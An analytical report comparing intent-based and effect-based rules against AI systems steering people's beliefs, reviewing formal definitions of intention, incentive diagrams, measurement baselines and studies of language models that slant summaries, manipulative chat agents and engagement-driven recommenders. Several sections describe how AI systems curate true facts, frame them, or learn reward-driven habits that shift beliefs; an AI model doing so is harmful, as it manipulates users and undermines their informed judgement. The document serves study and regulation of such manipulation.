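# Intent-based and effect-based rules against AI steering of human beliefs

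## What counts as steering beliefs, and two ways to forbid it

An AI system steers a person's beliefs when what it says, shows, ranks or leaves out changes what that person believes, whether or not anyone wanted the change. Search engines, news feeds and chat assistants all do this to some degree, because they select what people see from more material than anyone could read. A rule against steering can take two forms. An intent-based standard forbids acting in order to change beliefs. An effect-based standard forbids moving beliefs too far from what they would otherwise have been, whatever the purpose.

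Suppose a reader asks an AI assistant about a proposed policy. There are twenty true pieces of evidence about it, twelve for and eight against. The assistant shows the reader six, four for and two against, and the reader comes away more favourable to the policy. The assistant made no argument, but it curated the evidence, which means it chose, ordered and omitted material without stating anything false.

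The four-to-two split is weak evidence of anything. Six items drawn at random from the twenty would include 3.6 favourable ones on average, and four-to-two is the most likely single result, at about 36% of draws. But there are 13,860 ways to pick four favourable items and two unfavourable ones. Some combine the four best points in favour with the two weakest objections, and others combine the four weakest points with the two best objections. A reader who sees only the six cannot tell which kind of selection they got.

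### Why bans on falsehood and persuasion fall short

A ban on false statements does not cover this case, because nothing said is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a human example, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same worry about nutrition labels, which are accurate but may push shoppers to choose by health instead of taste.

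Language models do something similar when given a client's goal. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models six facts about a product or decision, three favourable and three adverse. Each model wrote one short summary under neutral instructions and another in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose program wanted more families in an insurance plan. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the summaries written with a goal still included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones, but the order and wording changed. The share of fact pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points, and every model's phrasing shifted towards the goal, as when one summary described an annual maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

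Most of this would pass checks for accuracy and completeness. The study is an imperfect match for the twenty-item example, though. A summary of six facts has room for all six, so the models had little reason to omit any, and slanted wording goes beyond curation in the strict sense. The study also did not measure anyone's beliefs, but two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries with the full evidence. They picked the goal-driven summary as the one giving an unduly favourable impression in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs that scored highest for distortion, and in 14% on the 25 that scored lowest.

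A ban on persuasive messages looks more promising, but what it covers depends on how persuasion is defined. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as influence "directed at" changing a person's belief or behaviour. Under that definition, the ban does not apply if the assistant picked its six items for brevity, because the choice was not directed at changing the reader's beliefs.

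A ban that exempts honest persuasion may allow even a deliberate selection of facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which works by providing relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Six true and relevant items look like rational persuasion, which the paper treats as harmless as a process. But the paper also lists cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can make persuasion harmful, so the same six items can fit either category. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A filter for manipulative cues, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, would find none in six plain statements.

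A rule that judges one message at a time can also miss bias that appears only across many messages. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests, such as requests to criticise Islam and to criticise Christianity, and had another model score each pair of answers for uneven treatment. These scores, too, measure the texts rather than their effect on readers. The best commercial model reached 47.4% on the scale of even-handed rhetoric. Each choice, such as adding a caveat for one side or putting a harder question to the other, was defensible on its own, and the bias showed only in aggregate.

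### Two draft rules

The intent-based standard, as a draft rule, might read:

> Neither an AI system nor anyone who builds or deploys it may choose what a person sees in order to change what that person believes.

And the effect-based standard:

> An AI system may not move people's beliefs by more than a stated amount from what they would believe under a stated baseline.

To apply the first draft to the example, an investigator has to find out why the assistant chose these six items. This means determining whether a prediction of the reader's reaction influenced the choice, and whether the assistant would have chosen differently if it had expected these items to leave the reader's opinion unchanged. Formal definitions of intention differ on how to make these questions precise, but under all of them an attempt to change the reader's opinion breaks the rule whether or not it succeeds.

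Under the second draft, a violation depends on how the assistant affects readers' beliefs, not on its reasons. An investigator needs to measure what readers believe afterwards, estimate what they would have believed under the baseline, and apply a threshold for how large a difference breaks the rule. The baseline might be all twenty items, a random six or no assistant at all, and the choice can change the verdict.

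Nobody can observe the same reader both with and without the assistant, so its effect has to be estimated from groups. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who talked with a manipulative AI agent moved an average of 15.30 points towards its objective on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25.00. With a spread that wide, a ten-point move by one reader is weak evidence that the agent influenced them. The average is also a simple before-and-after difference, so measuring how much of it the agent caused would require a comparison group that never talked with the agent.

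Each rule can forbid something the other allows. Suppose the assistant picks the six shortest items so that they fit on a phone screen, and those items happen to favour the policy. If this shifts readers' beliefs past the threshold, only the effect-based rule forbids it, because the shift is a side effect of choosing short items. Now suppose the assistant picks items to win the reader over, but the reader knows the subject well and does not change their mind. Only the intent-based rule forbids that.

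### Whose aim counts

An intent-based rule has to specify whether the intention that matters is the system's, the developer's or the deployer's. The system is the trained model that picks the items, the developer is the company that trained it, and the deployer is the business or government that puts it in front of readers, usually with its own instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, uses "developer" for the business building on the model, which this report calls a deployer. The early 2025 version included an instruction for models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which is a rule about aims.

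These parties may want different things. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a developer who selects training data so that the model defends a certain opinion, and commercial actors who use an assistant's intimate knowledge of its user to sell a product or change a political view. In the experiments of Giannouris and colleagues, only the deployer's side supplied the goal. The instructions stated what the institution wanted but not how to achieve it, so nobody told the model to put the good news first.

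In the twenty-item example, the deployer could be a ministry that wants support for its policy. The developer may have no view on the policy and may have trained the model on users' ratings. The model may have learned only that readers rate agreeable answers highly. So the answer to whether the six items were chosen to change beliefs may differ for the deployer, the developer and the model.

Carroll and colleagues focus on cases in which no human wanted the influence. A model can copy manipulative habits from the human writing in its training data, or training can reward it for influencing the people whose clicks and approval make up its score. Philosophers disagree about what to call this. The options in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include dropping the requirement of intent, denying that such a system manipulates anyone, and blaming a designer who took too little care. The intent-based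 draft avoids this choice by covering the model, the developer and the deployer, but enforcing it may require separate inquiries into the model's workings, the developer's training decisions and the deployer's instructions.

### Beliefs, preferences and behaviour

Both drafts concern beliefs, such as the belief that the policy would reduce accidents. Beliefs differ from preferences, such as caring more about accidents than about cost, and from behaviour, such as signing a petition. A reader who becomes "more favourable" may have changed their beliefs, their preferences or both, so a careful measurement would cover particular claims as well as overall support.

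Laws and studies often address the other two. The draft European Union wording of 2023 that El-Sayed and colleagues quote depended on whether a person's behaviour was distorted. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that much research on language models records only whether people switch sides or accept a recommendation. Such a study would not record a reader's move from mild to firm support for the policy.

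Changes in behaviour are a poor measure of changes in belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support by 0.15 standard deviations. But the effects on support and signing were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

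With so few conditions, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. This result matters more for curation, which works by supplying and withholding facts. A rule triggered only by changed behaviour may miss much of what curation does. Attitudes are not quite beliefs, but they are closer to beliefs than signatures are.

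### Four axes of manipulation

Many of these disputes depend on what "manipulation" means, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions vary, but do not settle on a definition. The two draft rules draw on different axes.

| Axis | What it concerns | In the twenty-item example | Role in the two standards |
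|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Whether influencing people would raise the system's reward in training | Readers who warm to the policy give the answer a better rating | Evidence under the intent-based standard |
| Intent | Whether the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves an objective | The assistant chose the six items for their expected effect on the reader | The test under the intent-based standard |
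| Covertness | How far people are unaware of the way a system is trying to change them | The reader does not know about the other fourteen items | Required by neither draft |
| Harm | Whether people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been | The reader's view fits the twenty items less well than it might have | The effect-based standard keeps the comparison and drops the judgement of better or worse |

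An incentive to manipulate people is weak evidence that a system does so, because the system may lack the data or capacity to act on it. A system with random settings could also, in principle, manipulate people without any incentive. Intent is closer to what most people object to, but researchers have no agreed way of measuring it in a machine. A definition that omits intent, however, also covers harmful behaviour that a system produces once while trying random actions.

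Defining steering by harm involves politics, because someone has to decide which changes of belief are bad. The effect-based draft avoids that decision by counting every change, so it forbids a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. The intent-based draft also forbids this program, because the program is meant to change what students believe. Both drafts therefore need a narrower scope. They could cover only what researchers call delicate states, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to specify a goal for such a state, and deliberate influence can easily damage it. Or the drafts could exempt influence that people have knowingly asked for.

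The exemption makes covertness relevant again. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats hidden purposes as central to manipulation, and some evidence suggests that hiding affects the result. When the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* pointed out the agent's tactics during the conversation, the average shift fell 78%, from 15.30 points to 3.30. Such notices may not have the same effect on curation, because six plain statements contain no tactic to point out. A notice would have to tell the reader what was missing. It is also doubtful that manipulation in general has to be covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to the person on the receiving end.

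The choice between the drafts depends on three practical questions. Which draft leaves less room for a deployer who wants support for the policy and can choose from thousands of selections, all true? Which can an outside auditor apply to a model whose inner workings nobody can read? And what should happen to the assistant that picked the six shortest items if its readers changed their minds but nobody intended that?

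## What it means for an AI system to aim at a belief

Enforcing the intent-based draft requires a test for when a machine does one thing in order to cause another. Researchers have proposed several such tests, which depend on distinguishing intentions from incentives. A system whose training rewards changes in belief has an incentive to cause them, but it intends a change only if it chose its action to cause that change, either as an end or as a means to something else.

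A system can have an incentive to do something without intending to do it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Agents trained on these levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that training gave the agents an incentive to reach the coin, but that they did not intend to get it. Similarly, an assistant might learn to put good news first because readers who liked the policy being described gave higher ratings, and then keep doing so out of habit, with any reader and on any subject.

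### Finding incentives with causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a map of what affects what in a decision. One node stands for the system's decision, another for the score it tries to maximise (its utility), and the rest for other relevant features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision shows what information the system has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

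Their example is a recommender that picks posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The recommender might therefore gain by changing opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate.

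Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. The test for one keeps the system's best available choice in place but replaces the user's opinion with the one that some other choice would have produced. If this changes the expected score for every optimal way of choosing, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score and X_d is the value that the opinion X would have taken under the other choice, d.

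Suppose the twenty-item assistant earns points for how favourable the reader's opinion becomes and for how readable the answer is. The most persuasive six items earn 6 points for opinion and 2 for readability, and no other selection beats their total of 8. A random six would earn 3 and 2, for a total of 5. If the reader saw the persuasive six but formed the opinion that the random six would have produced, the score would fall from 8 to 5, so the assistant has an incentive to control the reader's opinion. If it earned points only for readability, its score would stay at 2 despite the change in opinion.

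Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to change a person's opinion if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinion, to the score. If a reliable diagram has no such path, the system has no incentive to change the opinion. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the effects along it might be too weak to matter or might cancel out.

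Designers can also use the diagram to remove the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the user originally liked. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinion, although the posts may still change it as a side effect. The fix fails if the click predictions already include the influence of earlier posts.

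A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and drawing one requires knowing the causal links. Carroll and colleagues add that the right nodes are often unclear, because a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. They also point out that the time horizon matters. A recommender cannot addict anyone with a single post, so a system whose training counts only the next click has less to gain from slow changes in its users than one whose training counts a year of clicks.

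### When a system intends an outcome

Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing the action a system took with an alternative. To a first approximation, the system intended an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the system, had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire to get the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

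This version fails when someone acts for several reasons. In another of their examples, a donor gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing any one of them would not make keeping the money just as good. Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes, and count every outcome in the set as intended if no smaller set would make the alternative just as good. The donor also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but that is not in the smallest set, so it does not count as intended.

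The last refinement concerns circumstances outside the system's control. A system intends an outcome only in the situations where its choice makes a difference. If some readers would support the policy whatever they saw, the assistant does not intend their support, although it may intend the support of others. The full condition compares the chosen policy (the system's rule for acting) with an alternative:

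The chosen policy's expected score is no higher than the alternative's would be if the intended outcomes were fixed at the values they take under the chosen policy.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a video recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The viewer is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender can tell which. The viewer watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste, and the recommender scores 1 if they watch and 0 otherwise. Always matching the viewer's taste and always showing addictive content both earn the maximum score. Ward and colleagues conclude that a recommender with the addictive policy intends the viewer to watch, because any other policy would score just as well if the viewer were certain to watch anyway.

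The test's result depends on which alternative policy is compared with the addictive one. Showing everyone comedy scores 0.5 on average, because only viewers who prefer comedy watch. If viewers who prefer drama were certain to watch too, that policy would score 1, the same as the addictive policy, so the recommender with the addictive policy intends to make them watch. But if the alternative is matching each viewer's taste, the two policies score the same even when no outcome is guaranteed. The smallest sufficient set of outcomes is then empty, so the recommender intends nothing under this test.

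By the same reasoning, a recommender that satisfies viewers also intends them to watch. The example does not yet distinguish the helpful recommender from the harmful one, because it has no node for what addictive content does to a person. Suppose that addictive content creates a craving, and that a viewer with the craving watches anything. If the craving were guaranteed, showing everyone comedy would work just as well as showing them addictive content. The harmful recommender therefore intends the craving as a means, at least in viewers who prefer drama. The helpful recommender causes no craving, so it cannot intend one. Likewise, a test for steering beliefs needs a node for the belief.

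The twenty-item assistant has such a node. With the scores above, the persuasive six items earn 8 points and a random six earn 5. If the random six were certain to leave the reader just as favourable, they would earn 6 for opinion and 2 for readability, for the same total of 8. The assistant therefore intended the change in opinion. Now consider an assistant that scores only for brevity, where the six shortest items earn 5 points and a random six earn 2. Guaranteeing the reader's opinion would leave the random six at 2, so the change in opinion is a side effect.

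An assistant with both motives is harder to judge. Suppose the six persuasive items earn 4.2 points, 4.1 for readability and 0.1 for changing the reader's opinion, while a random six earn 2 for readability and nothing for opinion. Guaranteeing the readability alone would raise the random six to 4.1, still short of 4.2, so the smallest sufficient set also includes the opinion. Under this definition, the assistant intended to change the reader's opinion, even though it would have picked the same items if opinion had earned nothing. This prevents a deployer from escaping the rule by pointing to a second, innocent reason for the selection, but a rule based on this definition also needs a threshold for motives too small to matter.

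### Two other definitions

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That earlier definition uses much the same guarantee to decide whether someone intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives. For someone to intend a particular result, it must also be the best one they consider possible. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails.

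Ward and colleagues object to the "best possible" condition. If the best result for the assistant would be a reader who campaigns for the policy, and mild support is worth less, the assistant counts as intending only the campaigning. A rule based on this definition could miss the modest changes in belief that the assistant was most likely to cause and acted to bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise part of the problem, noting that people more often speak of hoping for an unlikely result than of intending it. They suggest that "hopes" might cover all reasonably good outcomes.

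Their paper explains more clearly than most that an agent's intent depends on the alternative its action is compared with. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, an assistant that shows six slanted items may intend to inform the reader when the alternative is giving no answer, but intend only the slant when the alternative is six random items. An intent-based rule therefore needs a stated alternative, much as an effect-based rule needs a baseline.

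The choice of variables in a model also affects which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. The person at the lever intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the person cannot imagine the collision and the death occurring separately.

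Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. Under his definition, an algorithm directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- It could foresee, by its own estimate, that the action might cause the result.
- It aimed at the result, or had other actions available that it foresaw were less likely to cause it.

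The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls implicit aim, makes his definition much broader than the other two. If the assistant that picks the six shortest items can predict that they will make readers more favourable than a random six would, it meets all four conditions, because it could have picked the random six. Ashton's definition therefore treats the change in belief as intended, while the definition of Ward and colleagues treats it as a side effect. Ashton defends implicit aim as a reflection of what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts and have to infer purpose from the choice itself. But the law already has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that the defendant knew were virtually certain. Implicit aim does not require that certainty, so it could count almost any foreseeable change in belief as intended.

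### Four hard cases

A student asks an AI tutor to correct a mistake, such as the belief that heavier objects always fall faster. The tutor chooses an explanation that will change the student's mind. If the student were certain to learn the truth anyway, the tutor would have no reason to choose that explanation over a one-word reply, so it intended to change the belief. The change in belief is intended under all three definitions, and the intent-based draft forbids what the tutor did.

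The second case is an assistant that picks items to persuade a reader who turns out to be impossible to persuade. For Ashton, intent does not depend on success, or even on success being likely. He cites an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss, but still intends to kill. This matters for systems that talk to millions of people, because a selection that persuades one reader in a hundred will probably fail with any given reader but will reliably persuade many people overall.

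Ward and colleagues' definition concerns outcomes that a system intentionally causes in particular situations. If the assistant considers it possible that this reader is persuadable, it intends the change in the situations where the reader is persuadable, but not in the situation where the reader is immovable. To cover failed attempts, a rule against attempts should therefore apply if the assistant intended a change in any situation it considered possible.

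In the third case, a system is scored only on reading time. It learns that people read for longer when they believe a policy threatens them, so it picks true items that lead them to believe this. Nobody asked it to change beliefs, but it does so as a means of increasing reading time. Ward and colleagues treat such means as intended, and so does the law. Ashton describes a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. An English court found that the defendant had intended to corrupt a public official.

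A defender of the system could redraw the diagram, as in the trolley example. Suppose that the items cause alarm, and that alarm causes both longer reading and the belief that the policy is dangerous. In this diagram, no path runs from the belief to reading time, so the system intends the alarm but not the belief. This defence depends on whether readers who felt alarmed without changing their beliefs would still read for longer. An experiment could test that, but the system's builder should not be free to settle it by drawing the diagram.

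In the last case, the system is neutral but its owner is partisan. A ministry tests ten assistants, none of which favours the policy, and deploys the one whose readers end up most favourable to it. The ministry intends to change readers' beliefs, although the assistant does not. If readers were certain to support the policy anyway, the ministry would have had no reason to prefer that assistant to the other nine. Ashton notes that someone who uses an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as someone who uses any other tool. The draft covers the ministry because it applies to anyone who deploys a system.

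Owners are harder to hold responsible when the system learned the behaviour by itself. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between algorithms, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's intentions because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output). Ashton reports a commentator's view that systems that learn their own behaviour may need different treatment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the test of intention to the design, counting an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This test could cover a developer who chose a reward because it would make readers favourable, but not one who never considered what readers would come to believe.

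### A rule that would forbid teaching

Like the tutor, anyone who answers a question normally wants the other person to believe the answer. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses a lecturer as its main example of a control incentive. The lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results, and so has an incentive to control both attendance and what the tests measure. A rule against every aim to change beliefs would forbid lectures, corrections and safety warnings, and would let an assistant speak only when it did not care whether anyone believed it.

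One narrower version forbids only hidden aims, so it allows the tutor, whose student knows what the tutor is trying to do. But openness comes in degrees. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. A banner that reads "this assistant supports the policy" reveals the attempt, but readers who have not seen the other fourteen items still cannot correct for the slant.

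A second version forbids aims that the user did not request. This permits the tutor, and also an assistant that writes a one-sided speech for someone practising for a debate. It forbids too much when users don't ask for something they need. For example, a person who asks an assistant to schedule two medicines should be told if the medicines are dangerous together, even if they didn't ask. The rule may also forbid too little, because someone who asks about the policy has asked to have their beliefs changed in some way, and a partisan deployer could argue that this request covers the slanted answer.

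What the user requested was an answer that depends on the evidence. Ward and colleagues have an example that helps to make this precise. A spy in an enemy navy wants its submarines to sail into minefields. The spy intends them to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. Similarly, an assistant that aims to inform would make readers more favourable if the evidence supported the policy and less favourable if it did not. A partisan assistant aims at support either way. The rule could be limited to aims of the second type:

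> Neither an AI system nor anyone who builds or deploys it may choose what a person sees in order to lead them to a conclusion fixed before the evidence is considered, unless the person has asked for a one-sided case.

This version still covers the ministry but allows the tutor and the unrequested warning, because the tutor's statements and the warning would have been different if the facts had been different. Its weakness is that an aim can be partly fixed. An assistant that favours the policy unless the evidence against it is overwhelming responds to evidence only slightly, and the rule would have to specify how much response is enough.

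### Whether a system needs a mind to intend anything

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues against using intentions at all. His first reason is that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, intentions or other mental states, and are likely to go on disagreeing. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to attribute a particular intention to a particular system, because people cannot rely on introspection and long experience as they do when understanding other people. The intentions of the humans involved cannot always be used instead. A political campaign might send personalised messages written by a language model, and some of them might mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

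Tarsney's second reason is that a system able to persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He therefore defines deception by its effects, measured against what people would believe after seeing the relevant information and having time to think.

Recent work supports the first part of his argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that large language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that a model has no single identity, because users can prompt it to play many roles. It also argues that studies of AI scheming often use mental language that their findings do not justify.

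The usual reply is that the formal definitions do not refer to minds. They depend on whether a system would have acted differently if an outcome had been guaranteed, a question that makes sense even for a system with no inner life. Carroll and colleagues say that their use of "intent" makes no claim about a theory of mind or moral status. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that language models have unified beliefs or intentions, but accepts words such as "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, which is how the formal definitions use the word.

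The reply answers the philosophical part of Tarsney's first objection. A regulator can ask whether an assistant would still pick the persuasive six for a reader who was certain to support the policy, without deciding whether the assistant has a mind. The reply also addresses the problem of multiple roles by applying the test to a model together with its instructions. The same model might intend to persuade when the ministry deploys it but not when a library does.

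Attributing an aim to a system is still difficult in practice, because Ward and colleagues' main definition depends on the system's own picture of cause and effect, which outsiders usually cannot see. Their second definition depends only on whether the system's behaviour changes when someone fixes the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that makes the best choice under every change to its circumstances and departs from its default only for a strictly higher score. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description, and they could interpret the result of one of their trials with GPT-4 in two opposite ways.

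Some systems may not fit any version. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn from reward which actions to repeat, without learning to predict what those actions will do. The paper argues that such an agent could meet a legal definition of intent that requires wanting a result, believing that an action might cause it, and acting because of that belief. But it concedes that calling a learned habit a belief may be too loose a use of the word. The assistant that puts good news first out of habit is one example. Training selected the habit for its effect on readers, but the assistant would keep it even with readers who were already convinced, so by the behavioural test it has no intention.

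Tarsney makes a similar point against definitions that depend on whether a system acts "as if" it had an aim. A system's behaviour might be too inconsistent to fit any coherent aim and still push people's beliefs in a consistent direction. An intent-based rule could apply to such a system only through the people who built or deployed it, and perhaps not even then.

Functional definitions do not answer the objection about danger, because they do not address the size of the effect. If six items chosen to persuade shift readers' beliefs as far as the six shortest items do, the effect on readers is the same. But intention can still help predict what a system will do next, and Tarsney allows in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. Suppose a regulator requires every answer to include three items on each side. An assistant that aims to make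 readers support the policy will look for the three strongest points in favour and the three weakest objections. An assistant that aims to keep its answer short will pick the three shortest items on each side, and any effect on readers' beliefs may shrink, disappear or reverse.

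## The baseline against which a belief shift is measured

An effect-based rule avoids questions about aims, but it depends on a number that no survey can supply directly. A belief shift is the difference between two averages:

Belief shift = average belief with the system − average belief under the baseline

Researchers can survey the system's users to measure their average belief with the system. They have to estimate the average under the baseline from other people, because the users did not experience the baseline.

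Researchers usually divide people at random into two groups and give the system to only one. The groups are then alike apart from chance, so the group without the system shows roughly what the other group would have believed without it. This method estimates the average shift but not each person's shift. If belief averages 60% in the group with the system and 50% in the other, the system may have moved everyone by ten points, or moved a fifth of them by fifty points and the rest not at all. The method also assumes that one person's beliefs do not depend on whether other people use the system, which is doubtful when participants talk to each other.

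An experiment cannot settle what the comparison group should see instead. Whoever writes the rule has to decide that.

### One answer, six baselines

In the twenty-item example, the reader sees four items in favour of a policy and two against. Suppose the belief being measured is that the policy would reduce accidents, and the reader starts at 50%. Each favourable item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the policy would reduce accidents as if it would not. A reader who treats the items as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each favourable item and divides them by 1.5 for each opposing one.

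The reader starts with odds of 1 to 1, a belief of 50%. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 four times and dividing by 1.5 twice gives 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a belief of 69%. The full record has twelve items for the policy and eight against, so it supports odds of 1.5⁴, about 5.06 to 1, or 84%. The answer therefore left the reader 19 points above their earlier belief and 14 points below what all the evidence supports.

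Other baselines give other results. The table makes up details where a baseline needs them, such as what the reader would otherwise have read.

| Baseline | Belief under the baseline | Shift when the reader ends at 69% |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's earlier belief | 50% | +19 points |
| No assistant, if the reader would have read a campaign leaflet with five favourable items | 88% | −19 points |
| Six items drawn at random, averaged over all possible draws | 60% | +9 points |
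| The six newest items, if two favour the policy and four oppose it | 31% | +38 points |
| All twenty items, weighed by the formula above | 84% | −14 points |
| The reader's own view after studying all twenty items, if they would settle on 55% | 55% | +14 points |

If the rule allows a shift of up to ten points in either direction, the assistant passes only when measured against the random draw. Measured against the leaflet or the full record, it fails because it left the reader too sceptical of the policy, even though most of the items it showed were favourable.

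### The reader's earlier belief

The simplest baseline is what the person believed before interacting with the AI. Measuring the shift takes only two surveys, but it assumes that nothing else would have changed the person's mind between them.

For a short conversation, it is often fair to assume that a person's belief would have stayed about the same without the AI's arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which argued against the theory, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group.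 *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, and belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points in the control group.

The control groups were necessary because the researchers admitted only people whose confidence was at or above the middle of the scale. Some people give an unusually high rating once and a more typical one the next time, so the average in such a group tends to fall without any intervention. This effect explained little of the change here. Describing a belief in detail might also make people doubt it, but *Just the Facts* found similar falls whether people first rated the theory before or after writing out their evidence for it.

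Over months or years, the earlier belief becomes a poor baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. A reader who held an outdated belief in January should have dropped it by December, but a rule with this baseline would count the correction as a shift.

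### No system, or a simpler one

People without an assistant still form beliefs by searching the web, asking a friend or reading a leaflet, so a baseline of "no system" does not isolate what the assistant did. In the table, the result depends as much on the leaflet as on the assistant. The leaflet leaned so far in favour of the policy that an assistant showing twice as many favourable items as opposing ones appears to push against it.

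Carroll and colleagues list several things that "no system" might mean for a recommender: a random selection, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Researchers have often chosen the newest posts first because it is simple and some platforms still offer it.

Twitter created this baseline on a large scale in 2016, when it began ranking posts by predicted relevance but left a random 1% of users with a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to calculate how much further politicians' posts reached under the ranking. In Canada, after adjusting for the groups' sizes, posts by the Conservatives reached 167% more people in the ranked group than in the chronological group, and posts by the Liberals reached 43% more. These figures don't measure whether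 the posts changed anyone's beliefs.

A chronological feed is itself slanted towards whoever posts most. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by making each followed account's visibility proportional to the number of its posts. A campaign that posts ten times a day would get ten times the exposure of a researcher who posts once a day. If the ranked feed reduced the campaign's share of exposure, that would count as a shift against the campaign relative to this baseline.

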